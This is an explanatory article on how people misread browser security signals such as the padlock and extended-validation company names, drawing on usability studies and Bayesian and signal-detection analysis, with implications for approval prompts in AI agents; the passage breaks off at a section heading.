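# Why people misread security signals, and what that means for letting AI agents act for them

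## What is a trust signal, and what would reading one correctly mean?

A trust signal is anything an interface shows that people use to decide whether to rely on a website, a program or an action. One example is a seal reading "certified" at the foot of a shop's checkout page. Browser makers have displayed trust signals for about thirty years, largely to protect people from phishing, in which a criminal poses as a bank, employer or other trusted party to steal passwords or money. Over the same period, researchers have measured how often people notice these signals, what people think they mean and whether people act on them.

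Similar questions now arise with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software. An agent told to book a train ticket opens the rail company's site, fills in the passenger's details and pays. The passenger will rarely watch every step, so they depend on what the agent's interface displays, much as a shopper depends on the browser.

Signals differ in how much they interrupt the user. A passive indicator, like the padlock that browsers long displayed beside a web address, sits on the screen while the user carries on. An interruptive warning, such as a full-page notice that replaces a suspected phishing site, stops the task until the user responds. An approval prompt stops an agent before it takes a particular action, such as sending a drafted email to forty customers, until the user allows or denies it.

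### The stages a signal must pass

For a signal to change what someone does, the interface has to display it, and the user then has to notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. This sequence comes from research on hazard warnings. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) traces a warning from a worker's attention, through comprehension, beliefs and motivation, to compliance. The process can end at any stage.

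Cranor's 2008 paper *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* adapted the model to computer security and added two causes of failure. Users may be unable to do what a message requires, even if they are willing. An attacker may also block or imitate the message, which rarely happens with a wet-floor sign. Researchers had already shown that a malicious server could make a browser display the lock icon when there was no encrypted connection.

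Losses at successive stages compound. In a hypothetical case where 90% of the people who reach each of the five stages get through it, only 59% end up acting on the signal (0.9⁵). Cranor warns that people skip and repeat steps, and offers the framework as a checklist for finding failures, not a precise model of the mind. Still, this compounding explains why a large improvement at one stage can produce a small change in behaviour.

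Cranor applied the checklist to the phishing warnings of the day, using a user study by Egelman and colleagues, and found failures at different stages. A passive warning in Internet Explorer usually appeared a few seconds after the page and vanished if the user had begun typing, so some people never saw it. Others mistook a warning for an ordinary "page not found" error. One person understood the warning but doubted it, reasoning that a site was unlikely to be dangerous if the browser still let users continue to it.

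In the oddest case, people believed the phishing email was genuine and the website was having temporary trouble. They kept clicking the link, saw the warning each time, and so never reached the fraudulent site. Someone who measured only behaviour would have counted them as successes, even though they had completely misunderstood the warning. This is a reason to measure what people believe separately from what they do.

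### When a signal carries information

A signal can pass every stage and still be worth very little. What it can tell anyone depends on how often it appears in good cases compared with bad ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derived the condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write *t* for "the site is trustworthy" and *s* for "the site shows the signal". Then

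P(t | s) = P(s | t) × P(t) / P(s)

Here P(t) is the chance that a site is trustworthy before anyone looks for the signal, and P(t | s) is the chance after they see it. Seeing the signal raises that chance only if P(s | t), the share of trustworthy sites that show it, is larger than P(s), the share of all sites that show it. Since P(s) is a weighted average of the rates among trustworthy and untrustworthy sites, this happens only if the signal appears more often on trustworthy sites than on untrustworthy ones. The size of that gap determines how much anyone should learn from the signal.

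An invented example shows how little a trust signal can reduce the chance of fraud. Suppose 2% of sites are fraudulent, and the signal appears on 95% of honest sites and 80% of fraudulent ones. Among 10,000 sites, 9,310 of the 9,800 honest ones and 160 of the 200 fraudulent ones show the signal. A visitor who sees it is therefore on one of 9,470 sites, of which 160 are fraudulent, so the chance of fraud has fallen from 2% to about 1.7%.

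The signal's absence is far more informative. Of the 530 sites that lack it, 40 are fraudulent, about 7.5%. A visitor who read the signal correctly would take almost no comfort from seeing it and be much more careful when it was missing. This is difficult with a passive indicator, because the visitor has to notice that something isn't there. If the signal were hard for fraudsters to get, and only 5% of their sites had it, its presence would be much more informative, lowering the chance of fraud to about 0.1%.

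Real signals can be worse than the invented one. Edelman examined the seal of TRUSTe, an organisation that certified websites' privacy practices for a fee, across roughly half a million popular sites. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up for emails and installed downloads, then recorded the spam and spyware that followed. Of the 924 certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified ones. The seal appeared on about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites but only 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so a shopper who read it correctly would have trusted a site slightly less for having it.

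Edelman attributed this to adverse selection. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices, and untrustworthy sites were disproportionately likely to seek its seal. The problem also seems to have grown. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by later measurements, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006, though Edelman had to assume that the sites had not changed character between those dates and the measurements. A signal that is informative when careful firms adopt it can stop being informative as less careful firms adopt it too.

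TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version circulated. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Those figures describe how much work certification involved, but they don't show whether certified sites were safer than the rest. A more serious objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules did not cover, such as how much email a site sent. Edelman conceded this but argued that shoppers took the seal as a general mark of good conduct. Edelman also disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

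The same condition applies to an approval prompt. If a prompt appears before every email an agent sends, it is just as likely to appear before a harmful email as a harmless one, so its appearance is no evidence of whether the email is harmful. Anything the user learns from the prompt has to come from its contents.

### Calibration and appropriate reliance

Deciding how much to trust a single site is a small version of a problem that engineers had studied for decades in cockpits and control rooms. In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* brought that research together and distinguished trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't always follow from trust. An operator may trust an automatic system and still not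 use it because switching it on takes too long.

Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how capable it is. When people trust a system more than its capability warrants, they tend to misuse it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. When people trust a system too little, they leave a useful tool unused, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controls. Lee and See treat both as failures, and appropriate reliance means avoiding them.

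So lower trust is not necessarily better calibrated. If an agent's actions are right 98% of the time, a user who believes it is always right is off by two percentage points, while one who believes it is right 70% of the time is off by 28 and will probably reject a lot of good work. People who are disposed to trust automation can also be vigilant. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This result surprised the field and comes from a single condition, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that suspicious people are automatically better supervisors.

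Being right on average isn't enough either. A user who trusts every action of that agent at exactly 98% is right about its overall reliability but can't tell which actions are bad. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether it attaches to particular functions and moments. If an agent summarised documents well but handled payments badly, a user whose trust had good specificity would rely on it for summaries and check the payments.

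What a person should do also depends on the stakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that going ahead with a fraudulent purchase is twenty times as bad as walking away from an honest one. Walking away then makes sense once the chance of fraud passes 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. In the earlier example, the chance of fraud was 1.7% for a site with the signal and 7.5% for a site without it, so it makes sense to buy only from the site with the signal. If going ahead with a fraudulent purchase were a hundred times as bad, the threshold would be about 1%, and a sensible person would walk away from both sites even if their trust were perfectly calibrated.

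### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

To find out whether a new design has improved people's judgement, researchers need to measure the ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones separately from the readiness to say no. Signal detection theory lets them do this. (The "signal" in its name is the thing a person is trying to detect, here a harmful case, not a trust signal.) When a user reviews an agent's requests, the hit rate is the share of harmful actions the user denies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the user denies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, also counts the rejection of a flawed recommendation as a hit.

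Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1 and 16% becomes roughly −1. A user who denies harmful and harmless actions equally often has a d′ of zero, whether that user denies a tenth of everything or nine tenths. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also gives the criterion c, which is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. Under the convention here, a positive c means the user is reluctant to deny, and a negative c means the user denies readily. Both formulas assume that the evidence for harmful and for harmless cases follows bell curves of equal width, which real data may only approximate.

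The table compares three invented versions of an approval prompt. The last two columns give the number of requests a user would deny out of 1,000, 20 of which are harmful.

| Prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Harmful actions denied | Harmless actions denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 12 | 98 |
| More alarming wording | 85% | 31% | 1.53 | −0.27 | 17 | 304 |
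| Clearer evidence | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 0.12 | 17 | 98 |

Both redesigns raise the hit rate from 60% to 85%, so a study that reported only the harmful actions caught would score them as equally good. But the alarming wording leaves d′ unchanged. It makes users more willing to refuse any request, so they stop five more harmful actions and 206 more harmless ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the stakes, but users' judgement hasn't improved. A user could catch every harmful action by denying every request without reading it. To show that judgement has improved, a study has to include harmless cases and report how often people rejected them.

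Phishing education has run into this problem. Anandpara, Dingman and colleagues (2007), in *Phishing IQ Tests Measure Fear, Not Ability*, gave 40 people questions from existing online quizzes and varied the share of phishing pages from 25% to 100%. The number of pages people flagged bore no relation to the number that were phishing. After standard anti-phishing education, the same people took a second test and flagged substantially more pages, again regardless of how many were phishing. On a quiz made up entirely of phishing pages, this extra suspicion would have raised their scores and looked like learning. With 40 participants, the study could have missed a modest amount of real skill.

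Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is not a safe substitute. In the example above, a user who approved all 1,000 requests would be right 98% of the time but would stop none of the bad ones. Accuracy can also stay the same while the way people decide changes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI decision aids and found similar overall accuracy across designs, but people using designs that recommended an answer came to require less evidence before deciding. Subject expertise did not protect them from this shift.

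## What did people think the browser padlock meant?

The padlock showed that the browser was connected to the website over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. When someone opens a page, the site's server sends the browser a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular domain name. The browser checks that the authority's signature is valid and that the domain name matches the one in the address bar. The browser and the server then agree on secret keys and encrypt everything they send each other.

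Someone snooping on a café's Wi-Fi therefore can't read a password on its way to the site or alter the page on its way back. But HTTPS doesn't protect people from the site itself, so a criminal who runs the site can read any password entered there.

### How phishing sites came to have it too

To get the most basic kind of certificate, an applicant only has to show control of the domain name, so a criminal who registers a name resembling a bank's can get one. Providers such as Let's Encrypt issue these certificates free. APWG, an industry association that tracks phishing, reported in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2021) that 94.5% of the certificates on phishing sites were of this basic kind. A certificate's finer details don't reliably identify phishing sites either. In *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) compared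 Danish phishing domains with popular and little-visited ones and found no single feature that reliably separated them.

Phishers took up HTTPS quickly. Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* cited figures from the security company PhishLabs showing that about 5% of phishing sites used it in the third quarter of 2016, 35% in early 2018 and 49% by the third quarter of 2018. PhishLabs put the share at four in five by the third quarter of 2020 and 83% in early 2021. Other counts are lower. One company that monitored Brazil found 56% in early 2021, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Volume of HTTPS Phishing Sites Surges 56% Annually* reported an estimate from the software company OpenText of 32% for 2021 and 49% for 2022. The level evidently depends on which collection of phishing sites is counted, but the PhishLabs and OpenText figures both rise steeply.

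By 2026, phishing sites were almost as likely as other sites to have a padlock. In *PhiShark2026*, Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) scanned phishing sites from two operational feeds between April and August and compared them with a random sample of sites that had passed two security screens. They obtained certificate data for 95.4% of the phishing scans and 98.6% of the others, which should be close to the shares with a padlock. If 2% of sites are fraudulent, as in the earlier example, seeing a signal with those rates lowers the chance of fraud to 1.94%.

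Ten years earlier, the padlock was much better evidence that a site was genuine. If 5% of phishing sites and half of honest ones had it in 2016 (the figure for honest sites is a guess), seeing it would have cut the chance of fraud from 2% to about 0.2%. Felt, Reeder and colleagues noted in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016) that a valid certificate had once been too difficult for a typical phishing site to get. So people who treated the padlock as the mark of a genuine site had learnt a rule that once worked, though for reasons that had little to do with what the icon meant. The rule stopped working as certificates became free and easy to get.

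### What 1,880 Chrome users thought

*It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on how people read the padlock. The researchers, all at Google, surveyed 1,880 people in the United States who had used Chrome in the previous week. Each person saw a picture of an unfamiliar online plant shop, in a phone or desktop layout to match the device they normally used. Beside the web address, the picture showed either the padlock, a "tune" icon of two small sliders like those on a settings menu, or nothing, chosen at random.

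Without clicking anything, respondents first rated whether the shop seemed trustworthy and secure and whether they would probably continue with an order, and briefly explained how they had decided. Next they marked where they would click to learn more. They then saw the panel that Chrome opens from the icon, which included a line saying the connection was secure, and rated the shop again. The researchers waited until the end to show everyone the padlock and ask what it meant, with a list of options to tick.

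On that last question, 74% ticked "the website is secure", 70% ticked that the connection was secure, and 51% ticked that it was safe to enter data. Only 11% gave the correct answer, a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with things the padlock doesn't guarantee, and 30% didn't expect a secure connection at all. The researchers counted both of these groups, 89% in total, as having misconceptions.

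Most people explained their judgement of the shop by its look, its layout or what it sold, and didn't mention the padlock. The table shows how many mentioned the padlock or its absence, and how many people would probably have continued with the order.

| Icon shown | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would continue: everyone | Would continue: those who mentioned it | Would continue: those who didn't |
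|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 44% | 74% | 89% | 63% |
| Tune icon | 23% | 53% | 21% | about 63% (calculated from the other figures) |
| No icon | 26% | 50% | 17% | 61% |

Removing the padlock cut the share of people who would continue from 74% to 50%, even though only a minority used it. The last two columns show why. People who didn't mention the icon gave almost the same answers whichever version they saw. Among those who did mention it, 89% were willing to continue when the padlock was there and 17% when it wasn't. A signal that most people ignore can still have a large average effect if a minority treat it as decisive.

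Some of those people may have made up their minds first and cited the padlock afterwards, so the split between the columns doesn't clearly show cause and effect. The overall fall is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the icons at random. But it was a fall in what people said they would do at an imaginary shop. The researchers suspected that people think about the icon less in real browsing, and that real shoppers, who want the goods, would be more likely to carry on without it.

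The first column also supports the idea that missing things are hard to notice. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of people who look for the padlock in each group, yet 44% remarked on the padlock when it was present and only 26% remarked on its absence.

The survey can't show whether the padlock helped anyone tell good shops from bad ones. The shop was legitimate in every version, so each order abandoned over a missing padlock was a false alarm. The icon also seems to have reassured people for the wrong reason. Among those who mentioned the padlock, 88% of the people with misconceptions agreed that the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood the icon correctly.

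Chrome's information panel then reassured most of the people who had remarked on the missing padlock, 78% of whom said they would probably continue after seeing it. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues concluded that browsers should explain connection security in the panel, which has room for text. But a phishing site with a valid certificate would show the same message about a secure connection, so much of this reassurance probably rested on the same misunderstanding.

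### Why other surveys got such different answers

Felt and colleagues had found seemingly opposite results. In 2015 they distributed a Chrome extension that offered users a short survey when they opened a suitable page. They asked 733 people who had just visited an HTTPS site, "What does the green symbol to the left of the URL mean to you?" The researchers coded only 1% of the answers as "don't know" or an incorrect theory, and judged most of the rest at least partly right.

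The sample accounts for some of the gap. Most of the extension's users had heard of it through technology websites and the Chrome Web Store. Across the whole survey, 90% of respondents were male and 71% were under 35. The researchers treated their results as an upper limit on what Chrome users in general understood.

The way a question is asked also affects the answers. People tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. Someone who typed "secure connection" might also have believed that the shop was honest, but wasn't asked about it. A list of options reveals such beliefs, but it may also lead people to tick things they had never thought about.

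The difference in scoring probably matters most. In 2016, Felt and colleagues gave credit for naming the protocol (34% of answers) and for mentioning security in general (36%), so they accepted "The website is secure." In 2022, von Zezschwitz and colleagues counted that answer as a misconception. If they had accepted every answer that included connection security, they would have reported that 70% of people understood the padlock, instead of 11%.

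Felt and colleagues came across the broader belief when they showed about 300 people a green lock with the word "Secure" and asked what someone might do to them on that page. Only 15% chose malware, although HTTPS doesn't stop a site from serving it, and 65% chose none of the listed dangers. The researchers concluded that people saw their icons as signs of security in general.

The lowest figure comes from a later British survey of 528 web users aged 18 to 86, described in Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* Of the 463 who answered the question about Chrome's padlock, 63% said they knew or thought they knew what it meant, but only 7% gave the correct meaning, that nobody else can read the data passing between browser and site. The question asked whether people knew what the icon meant, so some may have answered yes without giving a meaning, which would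 have lowered the score. The abstract of the journal article, Carroll (2023) in *Human-Browser Interaction*, reports that 69% of 528 participants did not fully understand the padlock, which would leave 31% who did, more than four times the 7%.

None of these percentages is a definitive rate of understanding. In all the surveys, though, a large share of people connected the padlock with security, and far fewer said it referred only to the connection. Carroll's figures also show that people were much more confident than they were correct. This makes the mistake harder to fix, because someone who thinks they know what an icon means has no reason to look it up.

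### What people did when the padlock disappeared

Surveys record what people say when asked to think about security. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, instead watched what people did while busy with other tasks. They brought 67 customers of one bank into classrooms at Harvard and gave them errands to do on the bank's website, such as finding the date of their last transaction. Twenty-eight used their own accounts. The others played a role with test accounts, and half of them first read that their character cared about protecting the password.

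For one of the logins, the researchers removed both signs of HTTPS, the lock icon and the "https" in the address. All 63 participants whose behavior they could verify entered their passwords, including 27 using their own accounts. None of them mentioned the missing signs when asked whether they'd had any difficulty with the task.

Zero out of 27 is still compatible with up to about one customer in ten noticing. The paper also points out that this bank told customers to look for a personal picture before typing their password, which may have drawn their attention away from the browser's signals.

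The main objection is that people in a laboratory may feel safe, or feel obliged to carry on. *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (andrewpatrick.ca, 2007) argued that students working through formal task sheets in a university building want to please the experimenters, finish the job and obey whoever seems to be in charge. Refusing to log in would have meant failing the task. The commentary questioned whether participants saw logging in as a risk at all. The study may also have lost its most cautious recruits. Three people declined to sign the consent form because they worried about their banking data, and five more said they had forgotten their login details, which might have been a polite excuse.

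Schechter and colleagues accepted part of this. The classroom may have felt safer than an internet café, and the consent form told participants that nobody would record sensitive information. But they also noted that people may be more careful when they know someone is watching, and that a real customer with a bill due has a stronger reason to log in than a study participant does.

Nobody reacted to the missing padlock, probably because hardly anyone noticed it was gone or thought it mattered. The missing recruits can't account for the result, because even if all eight had used their own accounts and refused to log in, 27 out of 35 people would still have entered their passwords. Feeling safe or obliged in that setting probably made people somewhat more compliant than they would be at home, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they were clearly able to refuse. When the same researchers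 later replaced the login page with a full-page warning, 14 of the 22 people using their own accounts did not log in, though two earlier clues may have made them suspicious by then.

People also had some reason to ignore the padlock in 2007. Many genuine sites put login forms on pages without HTTPS, according to the commentary, so people had often logged in without a padlock and come to no harm.

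The results of the two studies are consistent if people looked for the padlock only when they were already wondering whether to trust a site. When asked to judge an unfamiliar shop, about a quarter remarked that the padlock was missing. People checking a balance at their own bank weren't wondering whether to trust the site. The padlock could still do harm when it was present. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Ma and others in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS.

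### Chrome replaces the padlock

Google announced on 2 May 2023, in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon*, that Chrome would drop its padlock. That September, version 117 replaced it with the tune icon on desktop computers and Android phones. According to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, Google chose the new icon because it doesn't imply that a site is trustworthy and looks more clickable. On iPhones, where tapping the padlock did nothing, Chrome removed it without replacing it.

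In a passage reprinted by Chrome Unboxed, Google described the padlock as a leftover from a time when encryption was rare. HTTPS was once so unusual that Internet Explorer interrupted users to tell them when a connection used it. According to HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*, Google also argued that misunderstanding the padlock did harm, since nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and so displayed it.

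Chrome has in effect stopped labelling encrypted connections, which are the normal case, but it still marks unencrypted ones. The arithmetic supports that choice. With the 2026 rates and 2% of sites fraudulent, a site without a certificate has about a 6% chance of being fraudulent, three times the average, while a site with one is barely safer than average. But the label only helps people who understand it. When Felt and colleagues asked 596 people about the plain page icon that Chrome then showed for unencrypted sites, only 21% said it meant something wasn't secure.

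Evidence from the 2022 survey, conducted before the icon changed, was mixed on whether the new icon would improve people's judgement. Among people who hadn't mentioned the padlock, slightly more clicked the tune icon than the padlock to learn about the shop (32% against 26%). But overall, fewer clicked the tune icon (40% against 50%), and fewer were willing to buy from an honest shop when they saw it. That reluctance may fade as people stop expecting a padlock. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues pointed to field experiments in Chrome and Edge and called for results from real browsing. Those results would show whether people click and buy as before, but researchers would also have to record how often people continue on phishing sites to find out whether they judge sites better.

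## Did showing a verified company name help people judge a website?

The padlock showed that a connection was encrypted, but anyone typing in a card number also needs to know who will receive it. Extended validation (EV) certificates were supposed to provide that information. An EV certificate encrypts a connection no better than a basic one, but the certificate authority investigates the company behind the site before issuing it. For more than a decade, browsers displayed the verified company name in the address bar.

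### What the certificate authority checked

*Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse* (Saltaformaggio and Konte, 2019) lists seven checks that a certificate authority makes before issuing an extended validation certificate. The authority confirms that the applicant works for the company and is authorised to buy the certificate, that a government register lists the company as active, and that the company has existed for at least three years or can supply extra documents. It then verifies the company's physical address, telephone number and ownership of the domain, and phones the company. The process takes a few days to a few weeks.

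Internet Explorer 7, the first browser to mark extended validation certificates, turned the address bar green. Chrome and Firefox later put the company's legal name and country code beside the web address. A criminal could copy a bank's logo and register a nearly identical address, but wasn't supposed to be able to get a certificate in the bank's name.

The checks behind a verified company name establish that the company exists and controls the domain. They aren't meant to establish that it is honest or safe to deal with, as *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) points out. Even an accurate name can confuse people, because the certificate gives the company's legal name and customers know the brand. For example, visitors to mint.com, a personal finance site, saw the name "Intuit Inc."

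Two companies can also share a legal name. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and obtained a genuine EV certificate for it. The payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, and *Who killed the EV cert?* (Lindsay, 2026) recounts that a browser labelled both companies "Stripe, Inc." The certificate recorded the state of incorporation, but the address bar didn't show it, and few customers would have known which state to expect. Another researcher obtained a certificate for a company named "Identity Verified", which could have made a malicious site look as if the browser had verified it.

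### The green address bar in the laboratory

*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) reports a September 2006 test of whether the green bar helped people spot fake websites. The researchers randomly divided 27 people into three groups. Everyone first logged in to the genuine PayPal and Bank of the West sites. The control group never saw the green bar, the untrained group saw it without explanation, and the trained group saw it after reading about it in the browser's help file.

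Everyone then judged whether each of 12 sites was genuine or fraudulent. Some fakes had look-alike addresses, such as "bankofthevvest", with two v's in place of the w. Others were picture-in-picture attacks, in which the page shows a fake browser window with its own address bar.

The untrained group did about as well as the control group on every task, and none of its members said they had used the colour of the address bar. Four trained participants said they had, but the trained group was no better at spotting fakes. Its members were more likely than the others to accept a genuine PayPal page with a confusing layout, and more likely than the control group to accept the picture-in-picture fakes. Training seems to have made people more willing to accept pages in general.

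Jackson and colleagues traced this to the help file, which also described the browser's phishing warnings. Several people expected every fake site to trigger a warning, so when none appeared, they felt reassured and overlooked the missing green bar.

With an average of nine people per group, the study could detect only large effects, and the difference on the picture-in-picture pages barely reached statistical significance. The green bar was also new to all the participants. But the researchers had told them to look for fakes, which should have made them more attentive than people usually are when browsing. Thompson and colleagues describe a later laboratory study of 28 people with a similar outcome. Participants didn't notice Firefox's version of the display. Half noticed a more prominent redesign, but only a few seemed to use it in their decisions.

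### Chrome hides the name

By 2019, browsers had been showing EV certificates for over ten years, so people had had plenty of time to learn what the display meant. Thompson and colleagues, all at Google, tested whether the display affected ordinary browsing. For two weeks in January, they hid the company name from a random 1% of people using Chrome's standard release and left it visible for another 1%. Each group contained millions of installations. People in the first group still saw the padlock.

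The table gives some of the results for sites with EV certificates. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data.

| Behaviour | Name shown | Name hidden | Interval for the difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left by closing the tab, per page visit | 31.64% | 31.58% | −0.15 to +0.03 |
| Submitted a form, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% | −0.30 to +0.37 |
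| Accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a saved card | 55.52% | 55.91% | −1.21 to +1.99 |
| Started a download, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% | −1.05 to +0.38 |
| Opened the information panel, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% | −0.24 to −0.22 |

Hiding the name had no detectable effect on whether people stayed, submitted forms, paid with a saved card or downloaded files. It also had no detectable effect on how many pages they visited on EV sites or how long they spent there.

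The exception was the information panel, which people opened about twelve times as often when the company name was visible. Few of them did anything in the panel, and actions such as inspecting the certificate were about equally rare per page visit in both groups. People may have opened the panel because they were curious about the name, or clicked the name by accident because it took up so much space.

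The researchers also looked at each of the 20 most-visited EV sites. At one, average visits per user fell from 18.6 to 14.3 when the name was hidden, and the difference remained statistically significant after a correction for 60 comparisons. Falls at four other sites were no longer significant after the correction. The researchers couldn't adjust these counts for how much each group browsed overall, so the falls may reflect who happened to be in each group. Hiding the name could still have had a real effect at a few sites.

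### How much the null result proves

The experiment used genuine sites, so it didn't measure how many victims the company name had saved. But when the name was missing, people saw what a victim would see on a perfect copy of a familiar site, which is the usual page and a padlock. If people enter their details equally often with and without the name, it isn't helping them tell the original from the copy, and so adds almost nothing to their d′.

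"No significant difference" is also much more informative with millions of users than it was with 27. The interval for forms rules out an average fall of more than about 0.3 percentage points from 43%. But Chrome counted every kind of form, including low-risk ones. If a tenth of the submissions were logins (an invented share), logins could have dropped by about 7% with only a 0.3-point fall overall. A small group of careful customers could therefore have gone undetected.

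People might have been cautious in ways the data would not show, such as typing a throwaway password. The experiment also doesn't cover clumsier fakes, where a missing company name might prompt someone to check the address and see that it is wrong.

### Wrong countries and wrong addresses

Thompson and colleagues used surveys to study attacks that they couldn't safely imitate in people's browsers. They first considered the Stripe problem, in which a second company registers the same name elsewhere. They showed PayPal login pages to 592 people in the United States and login pages for the bank HSBC to 650 people in Britain. The country code beside the company name was correct, missing, or wrong (Mexico, Russia or Brazil).

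People's comfort with logging in didn't differ significantly between versions in either country. At most 8% of Americans and 5% of Britons in any version remarked on the code, and some who noticed it weren't worried. One wrote that they had never seen "MX" on a PayPal page, "but it seems legit". People who explained why they felt comfortable mostly cited familiarity, the padlock or the look of the page, and only 1% or 2% of them mentioned the EV display.

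Another survey, of 595 people, compared two versions of Apple's Safari browser. The older one replaced the web address with the verified company name, and the newer one showed the site's domain in green. The researchers again found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt. But among the Americans who explained their answers, 13% of those who saw the older version and 4% of those who saw the newer one complained that they couldn't see the address.

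The web address doesn't work much better as proof of identity. In the last survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. Whoever controls the end of a domain name controls everything before it, so this page belonged to tinyurl.com, not Google. The researchers tried Chrome's existing address bar and six designs that drew attention to the "tinyurl.com" part. When asked to identify the website, 85% said Google and 13% gave the correct answer. None of the designs, not even the one that showed only "tinyurl.com", made people significantly less comfortable about logging in.

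As in the padlock surveys, people were only judging pictures, and Thompson and colleagues argue that real users would pay even less attention.

### Better wording helped, though mostly with encryption

Biddle, van Oorschot and colleagues (2009), in *Browser Interfaces and Extended Validation SSL Certificates*, thought that confusing wording was part of the problem. In Internet Explorer 7, the box of details that opened when someone clicked the padlock used terms like "encrypted" and "server" that many people didn't understand. The researchers wrote plainer text and put "identity confidence" and "privacy protection" under separate headings. They then showed the old and new designs to 40 people at a university, with an imaginary bank as the example.

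With the redesign, 38 of the 40 people correctly answered that data sent to the bank's site was safe from interception when the bank had an EV certificate, compared with 29 using Microsoft's box. They also rated this information easier to find and understand in the redesign. When the site had a weaker kind of certificate, they were more certain that their data was safe with the redesign than with Microsoft's box.

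But these gains concerned encryption, which a basic certificate provides just as well. For EV certificates, the redesign did not significantly improve how easily people found or understood who owned the site, or how certain they were about it. Also, the right answer to the question about interception was yes for every connection compared, so more reassuring text alone could have raised the score.

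The clearest reason for caution comes from self-signed certificates, which a site issues to itself without any outside check. The number of people who knew their data was safe from interception with these certificates rose from 2 to 26 out of 40. People also became slightly more willing to enter their bank details, although the typical rating stayed below 2 on a seven-point scale. Learning something true about the connection had perhaps made them a little less careful about a site whose owner nobody had confirmed.

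The study shows that people can understand certificate details better when someone asks them to read a well-written box. It didn't test whether they would open the box unprompted or recognise an attack.

### A good signal that few people use

Certificate sellers defend EV certificates on different grounds, arguing that sites with them are rarely malicious. They cite a Georgia Tech study by Saltaformaggio and Konte, which the certificate company Sectigo sponsored, according to Sectigo's *Study finds 99 percent probability that websites with company branded address bars*. The researchers checked 2,604,344 domains with EV certificates against records of malware traffic, blacklists and criminal forums. They found 382 matches, including a Bank of Montreal careers site that was probably a target of fraudsters rather than malicious itself.

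That is a rate of about 0.015%. The paper gives a lower figure, under 0.013%, because its significance test subtracts two numbers in the wrong order. This error is small. The lack of a comparison group is more serious, because the rate for sites with ordinary certificates might be just as low.

The blacklist figures do allow a rough comparison. Of 90,953 blacklisted domains, 108, or about 0.12%, had an EV certificate. Among all domains, 2.6 million had one, which is more than 0.12% unless there were over 2.2 billion domains, several times the number registered. EV certificates were therefore rarer on blacklisted domains than on domains generally, so the sellers are probably right that the certificate carried information.

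An invented example shows why customers might still gain so little from a verified name. Suppose 2% of sites are fraudulent, and a verified name appears on 20% of honest sites and 0.5% of fraudulent ones. Seeing the name is strong evidence that a site is honest, because it cuts the chance of fraud to about 0.05%. Not seeing it raises the chance only to about 2.5%, because most honest sites don't have one either. A missing name is a strong warning only to a customer who remembers that this particular site normally shows one and notices that it is missing. The Chrome experiment suggests that very few customers did this.

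Getting people to rely on the name could also make it less reliable, because criminals would have more reason to obtain a verified name. Darknet markets already sell certification services to them, which Maimon, Wu and colleagues investigated in *Extended Validation in the Dark Web*.

### The EU brings verified names back

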